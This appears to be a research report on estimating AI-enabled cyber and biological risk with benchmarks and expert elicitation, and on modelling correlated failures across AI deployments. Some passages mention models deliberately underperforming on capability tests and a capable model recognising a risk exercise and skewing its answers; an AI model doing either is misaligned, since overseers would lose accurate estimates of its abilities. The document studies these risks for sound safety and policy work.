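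Both checks are useful but limited. Each depends only on income per person, so the number of groups cancels out, and we could not tell from either check if the true number was 1 or 40. They also cover only the ransoms, while recovery costs make up four-fifths of the estimated harm.

A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested. Reviewers who start from a finished number may also stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring, and so only partly correct a moderate error.

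For some attacks the historical baseline is zero. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, an analyst can't estimate how many times more often they will do so with AI, and has to estimate the new rate directly.

### Tying a test score to a probability

Analysts next estimate how each number in the baseline changes when attackers have AI. Direct evidence is scarce, so they use key risk indicators, measurements that provide indirect evidence for a number in the risk model. Incident reports and uplift studies could also serve as indicators, but Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are cheap and researchers can run them on every new model.

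They wanted benchmarks that other researchers trusted, that resembled the steps of a real attack, and on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. They also wanted tasks that they could rank by difficulty. Of 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, they chose two:

- **Cybench** has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in fields such as cryptography and web security. Its measure of difficulty is the time that the fastest human team needed.
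- **BountyBench** has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An AI agent has to find, exploit or repair them.

To connect a benchmark to the risk model, the analyst asks experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at a given step if a particular benchmark task were the hardest one the AI could do. This means that the AI solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at harder ones. Because attackers don't need to solve that exact task, the experts consider what else such an AI would probably be good at.

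The method began with *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which asked experts to estimate only the probability that attackers would develop working malware with an AI's help. The baseline without AI was 25 per cent, and the experts gave a new estimate for each of five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty.

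With the experts' answers for several tasks, an analyst can read off the probability for any model whose score is known, including new ones, without consulting the experts again. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the baseline chance of breaking in was 60 per cent. The most likely value rose to 66 per cent for the best AI of October 2025 and to 77 per cent for an AI that could do the hardest BountyBench task.

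This only works neatly if models solve tasks in order of difficulty, which they don't. The best agent Murray and colleagues knew of had found five BountyBench flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their ranking of 47 tasks. They added these positions to get 113. The first 14 positions add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so they treated task 14 as the hardest the agent could do.

The experts' estimates for this agent therefore apply to an AI that solves all of the first 14 tasks and usually fails at the rest. The real agent had solved two of the first 14 tasks and also solved three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect. It may overstate the agent's reliability and understate how hard a task it can solve, and these errors may not cancel out.

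Some steps also have no suitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues used Cybench for the step in which criminals persuade a victim to pay, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some idea of how well an AI could lock the files. They admit that neither benchmark is ideal for judging ransom negotiations. Neither tests the writing of deceptive emails, so a higher score should change an estimate for phishing only to the extent that AI's skill at writing such emails improves along with the skills the benchmarks test.

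### The IDEA protocol

If experts simply met and agreed on a number, the most senior or most talkative could decide it. The IDEA protocol is meant to prevent this. It is a version of the Delphi method, a way of questioning experts in rounds that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. The name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, with reasons.
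2. **Discuss.** The experts compare answers and question one another's reasons.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private, and may change the first answer or keep it.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second set of answers.

For each number, the experts give the four answers described earlier: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence in the range.

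Experts need to be asked how confident they are in their ranges because people mean different things by "plausible". Suppose two experts both give a range of 40 to 70 per cent, with a best guess of 55, but one is 80 per cent confident in that range and the other only 50 per cent. If their beliefs roughly follow a bell curve, the first expert's 90 per cent range is 36 to 74, and the second's is 18 to 92. Without the confidence question, an analyst would treat the two answers as identical.

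Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. They all worked on the same scenario, ransomware against small companies. In each round, each expert had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI capability, giving four answers for each of the 50 estimates. To save effort, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. The experts worked on their own for several weeks and met once online, where people with a strong record in forecasting led the discussion.

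The discussion raised considerations that no hacking test covers. Some experts doubted that AI would create many new ransomware groups, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by a ransomware developer. One developer, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that new groups could use old, freely available ransomware code. But victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the group's name, and AI can't quickly give a new group a reputation.

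The answers also had visible flaws. One expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts who disagree with the rest of the group have some reason to give wider ranges, so Murray and colleagues measured how strongly the width of each expert's ranges correlated with their distance from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. Some of the outliers were probably overconfident, though the whole group could also have been wrong.

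### Nine kinds of cyberattack

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer under five professional profiles, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst. The model produced thousands of estimates, and one human expert looked through them for implausible values.

The last column of the table compares expected annual harm with the best AI of October 2025 and without AI.

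| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Redirects a company's invoice payments by deceptive email | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Buy stolen passwords, take data and demand money | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Steal passwords by email and sell them | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flood a company's website with traffic until it fails | Higher |
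| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading cyber institution | Cuts the power at a regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Cuts the power at a major electricity company | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Steals weapons designs | Lower |

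Seven of the nine scenarios therefore showed an increase. The two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful, because they came at least partly from the shape of the ranges, as explained earlier. Murray and colleagues found no consistent difference between how much AI helped weak attackers and how much it helped strong ones. According to the simulated experts for the major electricity company scenario, current AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

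All the estimates assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or run a modified open model. If safeguards kept some attackers out, the increase would be smaller. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance of gaining access as a factor once safeguards are harder to bypass.

The results for ransomware against small companies show how uncertain the estimates are. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile in brackets where available.

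| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
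| Total annual harm | – | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The $103 million isn't comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution from a simulation. For a rough like-for-like comparison, one can calculate the figures with AI the same way as the baseline, by multiplying the most likely values for every step. This gives about $260 million for the AI of 2025, or 2.5 times the baseline, and about $590 million for an AI that solves every task, or almost 6 times the baseline.

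These multiples are only a rough guide to size. The top of the 90 per cent range for the AI of 2025 is about 200 times the bottom, and most of that range overlaps with the range for the stronger AI. Murray and colleagues warn against relying on the exact figures, but think the results can help to decide which risks deserve attention first. That requires the errors to be similar across scenarios, and the two apparent decreases are a sign that they may not be.

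### Where human and simulated experts disagreed

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies, the only one in the study where their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of breaking in, were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent apart. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower.

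The differences multiplied in the estimates of total harm. Human experts expected a much larger rise than the simulated experts did at both levels of AI capability, sometimes more than ten times larger. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts also became less certain and gave more weight to extreme losses. The simulated experts showed neither trend, and sometimes gave a lower estimate for a stronger AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

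If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their results are too low. The nine human experts may also have overestimated, since estimates of large numbers have no upper limit and a few high guesses can raise the average. Nobody knows the true figure for either group.

### When models reach the top of the benchmark

Cybench was already becoming less useful as a measure when the study appeared. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of its tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55 per cent of the 37 tasks Anthropic had tested it on. On BountyBench, the highest known score for finding flaws was still 12.5 per cent.

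Models have improved a great deal since October 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has attacked unknown flaws, which is harder than solving competition puzzles or finding flaws that someone has already reported. In late 2026, an analyst should therefore treat the October 2025 column as out of date and start from the column for an AI that solves every task.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. After that, mapping scores to risk produces the same estimate for every new model. If two models released six months apart both solve all of Cybench, the risk model will assign them the same probability of success, even though the second may be able to run an entire attack by itself.

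The conditional question also stops making sense once a model passes the hardest task. Experts answered it for an AI that fails at anything harder than the given task, but nobody has established where this model starts to fail. Their estimate for the hardest task is therefore a lower bound on what attackers gain from AI. Total harm could be lower than that estimate implies, because companies can use the same AI to find and repair their own flaws.

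A perfect score can also lead an analyst to overestimate the risk. If a developer trained its model on the benchmark's tasks, the model may have memorised solutions that don't help it with a new target.

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one means the experts have to make new estimates, because each estimate is tied to a particular task. This takes human experts weeks or months, and the new benchmark may be close to saturation by the time they finish. Jackson and colleagues see promise in more open-ended tests, such as the simulated computer networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. An AI's progress through a realistic network is closer to the steps of an actual attack, and the network's designers can add defences when models get too good.

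### The case for simulated experts

The best practical argument for using language models as simulated experts is that they can redo every estimate whenever a new model or benchmark appears. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and that the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 study of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years. Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well enough to answer the questions, and even fewer know both AI and biological weapons.

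To check such estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used the published scores of AI agents on three benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which contains 1,507 flaws from open-source software projects. Fritz also worked on the nine-scenario study. They hid one score at a time and had a panel of five simulated experts estimate it from the others. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

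| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels clearly did better than a simple guess, but most of the improvement came from the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, the estimates for Cybench and CyberGym no longer rose with the true scores. The language models had evidently learned which agents were stronger, which is useful but different from learning how often a criminal gang manages to destroy a company's backups.

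The panels were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. An analyst who fed them directly into a simulation would get a result that looked more certain than it should.

There is also some evidence that the estimates are consistent. Murray and colleagues had their simulated experts estimate the same increase from each of two benchmarks that test similar skills, using models with known scores on both. The estimates from the two benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

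Being able to repeat the exercise cheaply also helps analysts find and fix unclear questions. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with simulated experts, one answer differed systematically from the human panel's. They read the written reasons and found that the question was ambiguous about what the experts should assume. With clearer wording, the estimates became consistent. A human panel might have disbanded before anyone noticed the problem. However, an analyst who already knows the human answer could keep rewording a question until the simulated answer matches, so it would be safer to settle the wording before comparing the two.

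### The case against them

The most basic objection is that nobody can check the estimates that matter. The test above used benchmark scores that had been measured, but no one has measured the chance that a gang with a hypothetical AI gets into an average small company. Human panels are only a partial substitute for that measurement. Murray and colleagues report that, in an earlier test, simulated experts' answers closely matched those of one group of human experts but not those of another.

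Bias is a second concern. Selby and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues, found that language models are biased towards situations common in their training data and that different models give inconsistent answers. Estimates may therefore be better for much-reported types of attack than for obscure ones. Five profiles run on one language model are also less independent than five people. Their answers varied less than the human experts' answers did, and readers could mistake this for agreement.

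Using AI to estimate the risk of AI is also circular. The nine-scenario study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the experts, and the model's Cybench score helped define the best AI of the time. The model was in effect estimating how much harm criminals could do with a system about as capable as itself. If it underestimated its own abilities, the same mistake would have entered every scenario.

Jackson and colleagues also raise the possibility that a more capable model might recognise such an exercise and skew its answers. The nine-scenario study contains no evidence that this happened. But a company that used its own model to estimate the risk of releasing that model would struggle to persuade a regulator that the model hadn't skewed its answers.

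Using models from several developers would reduce this problem, although they may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Policymakers may still trust a human panel more, even where its forecasts are no better. A reasonable compromise is to have simulated experts estimate all the numbers first, then ask human experts about the few that affect the result most. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts would start with the number of groups, because the range is wide and simulated and human experts tend to disagree most about it.

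### Biological risk and loss of control

Researchers have also used conditional questions to estimate biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if language models acquired several hypothetical capabilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The forecasts were for 2028, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

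The estimated annual risk rises fivefold, to 1.5 per cent. Taken at face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. But the baseline here is also a judgement, whereas analysts of ransomware could at least compare their figure with the ransoms victims had paid. An annual risk of 1.5 per cent means one such epidemic every 67 years on average, so even a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

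Loss of control over an AI system has no baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without AI. "Uplift" would have no meaning, so experts would have to estimate the probability directly. Jackson and colleagues also know of no equivalent to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Two panels could therefore agree about what an AI can do but estimate different probabilities, because they divided the path to harm into different steps.

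## Calculating the risk of many deployments failing together

Suppose ten hospitals assess their AI assistants separately, and each correctly reports a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. A regulator can add the ten figures to get the expected number of failures, 0.1 a year. But patients can go elsewhere if one or two hospitals have a failure, and perhaps not if five do. The regulator therefore needs to know the chance of five or more failures, and cannot calculate it from the ten reports because each covers only one hospital.

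### Ten deployments and one shared fault

If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more in the same year is:

P(at least 5 fail) = Σₖ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k deployments out of ten. The result is about 2.4 in 100 million.

Now suppose all ten assistants run on one model, which has a 0.5 per cent chance of a fault that makes them all fail, and each hospital has a further chance of about 0.5 per cent of a failure from its own causes. Each deployment still has a 1 per cent chance of failure, and the expected number of failures is still 0.1, so none of the ten reports would change. But the chance that five or more fail is now about 0.5 per cent, some 200,000 times higher than when the failures were independent. A shared fault would also make the assistants fail at the same time, whereas independent failures could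 be months apart.

The regulator might ask five of the hospitals to move to another model with the same fault rate, whose faults are independent of the first model's. A fault in either model would then take out five hospitals, so the chance of losing at least five doubles to about 1 per cent. The chance of losing all ten falls to 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000, 200 times lower than before.

| Models in use | At least one fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
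|---|---|---|---|
| One for all ten deployments | 5.4% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Two, with five deployments each | 5.9% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Five, with two deployments each | 7.3% | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 300 billion |
| Ten, with one deployment each | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The expected number of failures is 0.1 in every row. With more models, failures are spread over more years, so years with at least one failure are more common, but fewer hospitals fail at once. Whether two models are better than one depends on how many simultaneous failures the region can absorb. If five would overwhelm it, the regulator has made things worse, because five hospitals failing together is now more likely.

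The smallest figures in the table are not reliable estimates of the risk, because they assume that different models have independent faults. When the calculated odds are 1 in 300 billion, a joint failure is far more likely to come from a cause the calculation leaves out than from one it includes.

### Common-cause models from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers meet the same problem with backup equipment. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands, both will fail together only once in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. Zio (2025) warns in lecture slides that dependent failures can defeat redundant barriers, and that an analyst who leaves them out may grossly underestimate the risk.

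The simplest remedy is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability *p* into a part βp from causes that hit every component and a part (1 − β)p from causes of its own. For *m* components:

P(all m fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵐ

With β = 0.1, the two pumps fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about once in 900 demands. For the hospitals using one model, β was 0.5.

The model needs only one number beyond the individual failure rates, but it assumes that a shared cause disables either every deployment or none. A bad update might instead affect only seven of the ten hospitals, the ones that install updates automatically.

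The alpha-factor model allows for such partial failures. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted common-cause models. Each factor is a share of recorded failure events:

αₖ = (events in which exactly k components failed) / (all failure events)

Suppose analysts had records of 100 failure events in groups of three deployments. In 90 of them one deployment failed, in seven two failed, and in three all three failed. The factors are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. If such a group has two failure events a year, all three deployments will fail together an average of 0.06 times a year, or about once every 17 years. The beta-factor model cannot represent the seven events in which two deployments failed.

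American regulators have the records to do this for power plants. Using a national database of failures, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that α₂ is about 1.1 per cent for one class of motor-driven pumps. The value varies by cause: 3.5 per cent for environmental causes such as fire or debris, 1.9 per cent for human error and 1.5 per cent for faulty design. Even for power plants, the evidence is becoming scarcer because plants have become safer. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect that analysts may need a new way to estimate the factors.

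No such database exists for AI, and borrowing the pump values would be a mistake. The shared part of the risk is probably much larger for AI because every copy of a model contains the same flaw, whereas two pumps can wear out at different times. Ma and colleagues are similarly cautious about digital control systems. Where one digital failure would affect many components, they advise analysts to model that dependency explicitly instead of representing it with a ratio.

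### A common parent in a Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, the analyst adds a variable for the shared cause, such as "model M has a serious fault this year", and draws an arrow from it to each deployment. This variable is called a common parent. Each deployment then needs two probabilities of failure, one for a year with the fault and one for a year without it. Including the probability of the fault itself, ten deployments need 21 numbers, while a complete table of every combination of failures would need 1,023.

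The two probabilities can differ between hospitals, which makes it possible to represent local safeguards. Suppose the fault occurs with probability 0.5 per cent as before, but staff at each hospital have a 40 per cent chance of catching it in time. If they catch it independently of one another, then:

P(all ten fail) ≈ 0.005 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 33,000

P(at least five fail) ≈ 0.005 × 0.83 ≈ 1 in 240

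The checks make a total failure far less likely but hardly change the chance of losing at least five hospitals, because a fault that gets past 60 per cent of the checks on average will usually hit that many. If all ten hospitals use the same AI tool for the checks, it will catch the fault everywhere or nowhere. The chance of losing all ten is then 0.005 × 0.6, or 1 in 333, about 100 times higher than with independent staff. Each hospital's own assessment would be the same in both cases.

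An analyst can add a parent only for a cause that somebody has identified, and the inventory of shared components is meant to identify such causes. Each added parent doubles the size of a deployment's table, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated values for these tables. They also say that some simpler cyber risk models, in the style of the Factor Analysis of Information Risk framework, avoid filling in such tables by treating variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

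A common parent can also represent a mistake by the analysts. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. Every risk estimate based on those tests would then be too low. They expect that uncertainty about whether this has happened would outweigh every other parameter in a network that included it.

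### Copulas

Sometimes an analyst has good reason to think that failures go together but cannot name the cause. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, with whatever dependence the analyst chooses. If F₁ to Fₙ are the separate distributions and C is the copula, then:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

C contains all the dependence between the deployments, and the separate assessments stay the same. With the most common type, the Gaussian copula, a computer draws ten correlated numbers, one for each deployment, each from a bell curve. A deployment fails if its number is in the lowest 1 per cent of its curve. The computer repeats this many times and counts how often five or more deployments fail.

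The choice of copula matters as much as the strength of the dependence. In the example with one shared model, any two hospitals fail together in about 0.5 per cent of years. A Gaussian copula can reproduce this exactly, with a correlation of 0.88 between the bell curves. Yet the two calculations disagree about larger groups:

| | Shared fault | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|
| One given deployment fails | 1% | 1% |
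| Two given deployments both fail | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| At least five of ten fail | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| All ten fail | 0.5% | 0.14% |

An analyst who looked only at pairs could not tell which column was right. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, the failure rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail. The gap between the columns widens as the group grows. With a shared fault, the chance that everything fails never drops below the chance of the fault, however many deployments there are, whereas with a Gaussian copula it keeps falling towards zero. A Gaussian copula is therefore a poor choice for modelling the risk of a single flaw in a model that thousands of products use.

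Copulas also need an estimate for each pair of parameters. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among *n* parameters, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. An expert who has spent weeks estimating ten parameters would then have to estimate 45 relationships between them, most of which nobody has measured, such as how the number of criminal groups varies with the success rate of their emails.

The estimated correlations must also be consistent with one another. If the correlation between A and B is 0.9, and that between B and C is 0.9, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. People who estimate each pair separately can easily violate this constraint, and correlations measured from data can violate it too. Chen compared 67 language models, which form 2,211 pairs, and had to adjust the measured correlations before they could be used in a Gaussian copula. Analysts often give every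 pair the same correlation, which keeps the work manageable but hides which pairs depend on each other most.

### What the independence assumption does to AI risk estimates

Murray and colleagues, whose nine cyberattack scenarios are the most developed estimates of AI risk so far, use only the second of these three tools. Their method allows for a common parent where they can name a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill. They mention copulas for cases where no cause is known, but leave them out for simplicity. For computational reasons, they also leave out some dependencies between parts of the network, including the link mentioned earlier between the number of attackers and their success rate.

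To see the effect of leaving out such a link, suppose criminals make either 100 or 300 attempts a year and either 2 or 6 per cent of them succeed, with the two values equally likely in each case.

| How the two quantities are related | Successful attacks per year | Average | Chance of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2, 6, 6 or 18 | 8 | 25% |
| Easy targets attract more attempts | 2 or 18 | 10 | 50% |
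| Heavy attack makes companies improve their defences | 6 | 6 | 0% |

In the ten-hospital example, the regulator added up the hospitals' failures, so dependence changed the chance of a bad year but not the expected number of failures. Here the quantities are multiplied, so dependence changes the average as well.

Murray and colleagues probably underestimate the risk of huge losses because their ranges cover only uncertainty about averages. They also assume that attempts and successes are independent, and they have not measured the effect of this assumption. If the two do rise together, the top of the true range is higher than the published one.

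However, assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. In the earlier ransomware example, criminals could break in by email (10 per cent) or through a software flaw (5 per cent), which gave 14.5 per cent for either route. If the companies with unpatched software are the same ones whose staff open bad emails, the true figure could be as low as 10 per cent. An analyst has to check each link separately to see whether assuming independence makes the estimate too high or too low. The link between volume and success deserves attention first because it affects the largest losses.

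### A warehouse example with borrowed data

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses copulas to model a company that introduces AI step by step. The company forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. A bad forecast slows the picking, so the stages depend on each other. Perrier compares the company without AI, with AI robots for picking only, and with AI at all three stages.

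No company has long records of how AI robots fail, so Perrier uses distributions that describe comparable, well-studied processes in place of the missing data. These "lookalike distributions" can be built in two ways.

If researchers have already measured ordinary warehouse robots, the analyst can start from their picking times and add a small chance ε of something much worse:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_robot(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

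In the example, the average time for normal picking falls from 10 units to 8, but 2 per cent of picking runs (ε) come from a distribution with very long delays.

Alternatively, the analyst can start by assuming that the AI performs just like the process it replaces. As records of the AI's performance come in, the analyst re-estimates the distribution and tests whether its shape still fits.

Perrier runs the simulation with a Gaussian copula and again with a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. The last two columns give value at risk and expected shortfall, which are standard measures of tail risk in finance.

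| | Average cost or delay | Level exceeded in 5% of runs | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI picking | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula, AI throughout | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI picking | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain, AI throughout | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the third row, with AI throughout, the level that the company exceeds in 5 per cent of runs is the lowest of the three copula results, but the average of the worst 5 per cent of runs is the highest. A manager who looked only at the first measure would conclude that full automation is safest.

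All the parameters are hypothetical, and the heavier tails appear because Perrier put them in, so the numbers are not evidence about AI. The two methods give opposite results on whether AI picking raises or lowers the risk, and because they use different inputs, nobody can tell which is right. The copula average of 13.0 is close to the sum of the three stages' averages, which suggests that the total mixes units by adding a percentage forecasting error to two lengths of time. Oddly, the "extreme" forecasting errors average about 4 points, while ordinary errors by the same AI average about 8.

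Borrowing data is still useful, as long as the analyst picks a process that fails in the same way. For a bad model update, the faulty security update that caused the worldwide outage of 2024 is a closer match than a warehouse robot. With new data, the analyst can correct the borrowed distribution quickly for everyday performance but slowly for rare failures. It takes about 150 runs without an extreme delay to cast serious doubt on a 2 per cent chance of one per run. For ten hospitals with a 0.5 per cent annual chance of failing together, it would take about 600 years without a joint failure.

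### How often different models make the same mistakes

The calculation for two models assumed that their faults were independent. Researchers have tested a similar assumption by giving many language models the same questions and comparing their errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

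Models also tend to make the same errors in professional work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

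Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole difference, but an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has few other chances of an interview.

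**From correlation to joint error.** A high correlation does not by itself tell an analyst how often two models are wrong together, because that also depends on how often each is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

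In one experiment, 15 open-weight models from five families judged whether statements were true, and simple classifiers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The correlation between paired models was 0.26 when they came from different families and 0.36 when they came from the same family. But two models from different families still both accepted the same false statement 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for two models from the same family. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for different families than for the same family (8.9 against 8.4 per cent). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so which models were paired mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

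Suppose two related models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.36. By the formula, they are both wrong 9.8 per cent of the time. If the buyer replaces one with an unrelated model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time, and the correlation falls to 0.26, the joint error is still 9.5 per cent, because the new model's extra mistakes offset nearly all the benefit of the lower correlation.

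Better models should make fewer joint errors, but using one model to check another may become less useful. Suppose two models' error rates each fall from 20 to 5 per cent while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The rate at which both models err on the same case falls from 8.8 to 3.1 per cent, but the share of one model's errors that the other also makes rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

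**Larger groups.** Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether one sentence followed from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation φ into the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the *k* models:

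effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. Under the same formula, adding more models with that correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and the correlation was highest between Claude and Gemini.

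Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings that most annotators did not share. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the effective number was only 2.7. For comparison, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten humans is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

Chen's study comes closest to what a joint risk calculation needs, because it counts how often all the models fail on the same problem. It covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Gaussian copulas fitted to the measured correlations predicted 2.1 to 2.3 per cent, and a copula that gives more weight to joint extremes predicted 2.6 per cent. Chen attributes the rest to a common shock, meaning that some problems cause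 every model to fail, as the shared fault did in the hospital example. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Mistakes in the answer key would also make all the models appear to fail together.

Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. But when the models had to answer 79 of the same questions in their own words, every model got the same ten wrong. With four options to choose from, some model in a large group will usually guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the risk that deployments that write summaries or code will fail together.

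### What several vendors protect against

These studies measure wrong answers to the same question, not how often two providers have an outage or release a bad update in the same week, so an analyst can't simply put a correlation of 0.39 from sentence pairs into a model of annual hospital failures. Outages at two providers with separate cloud regions and login services may well be close to independent, even if their models make many of the same mistakes.

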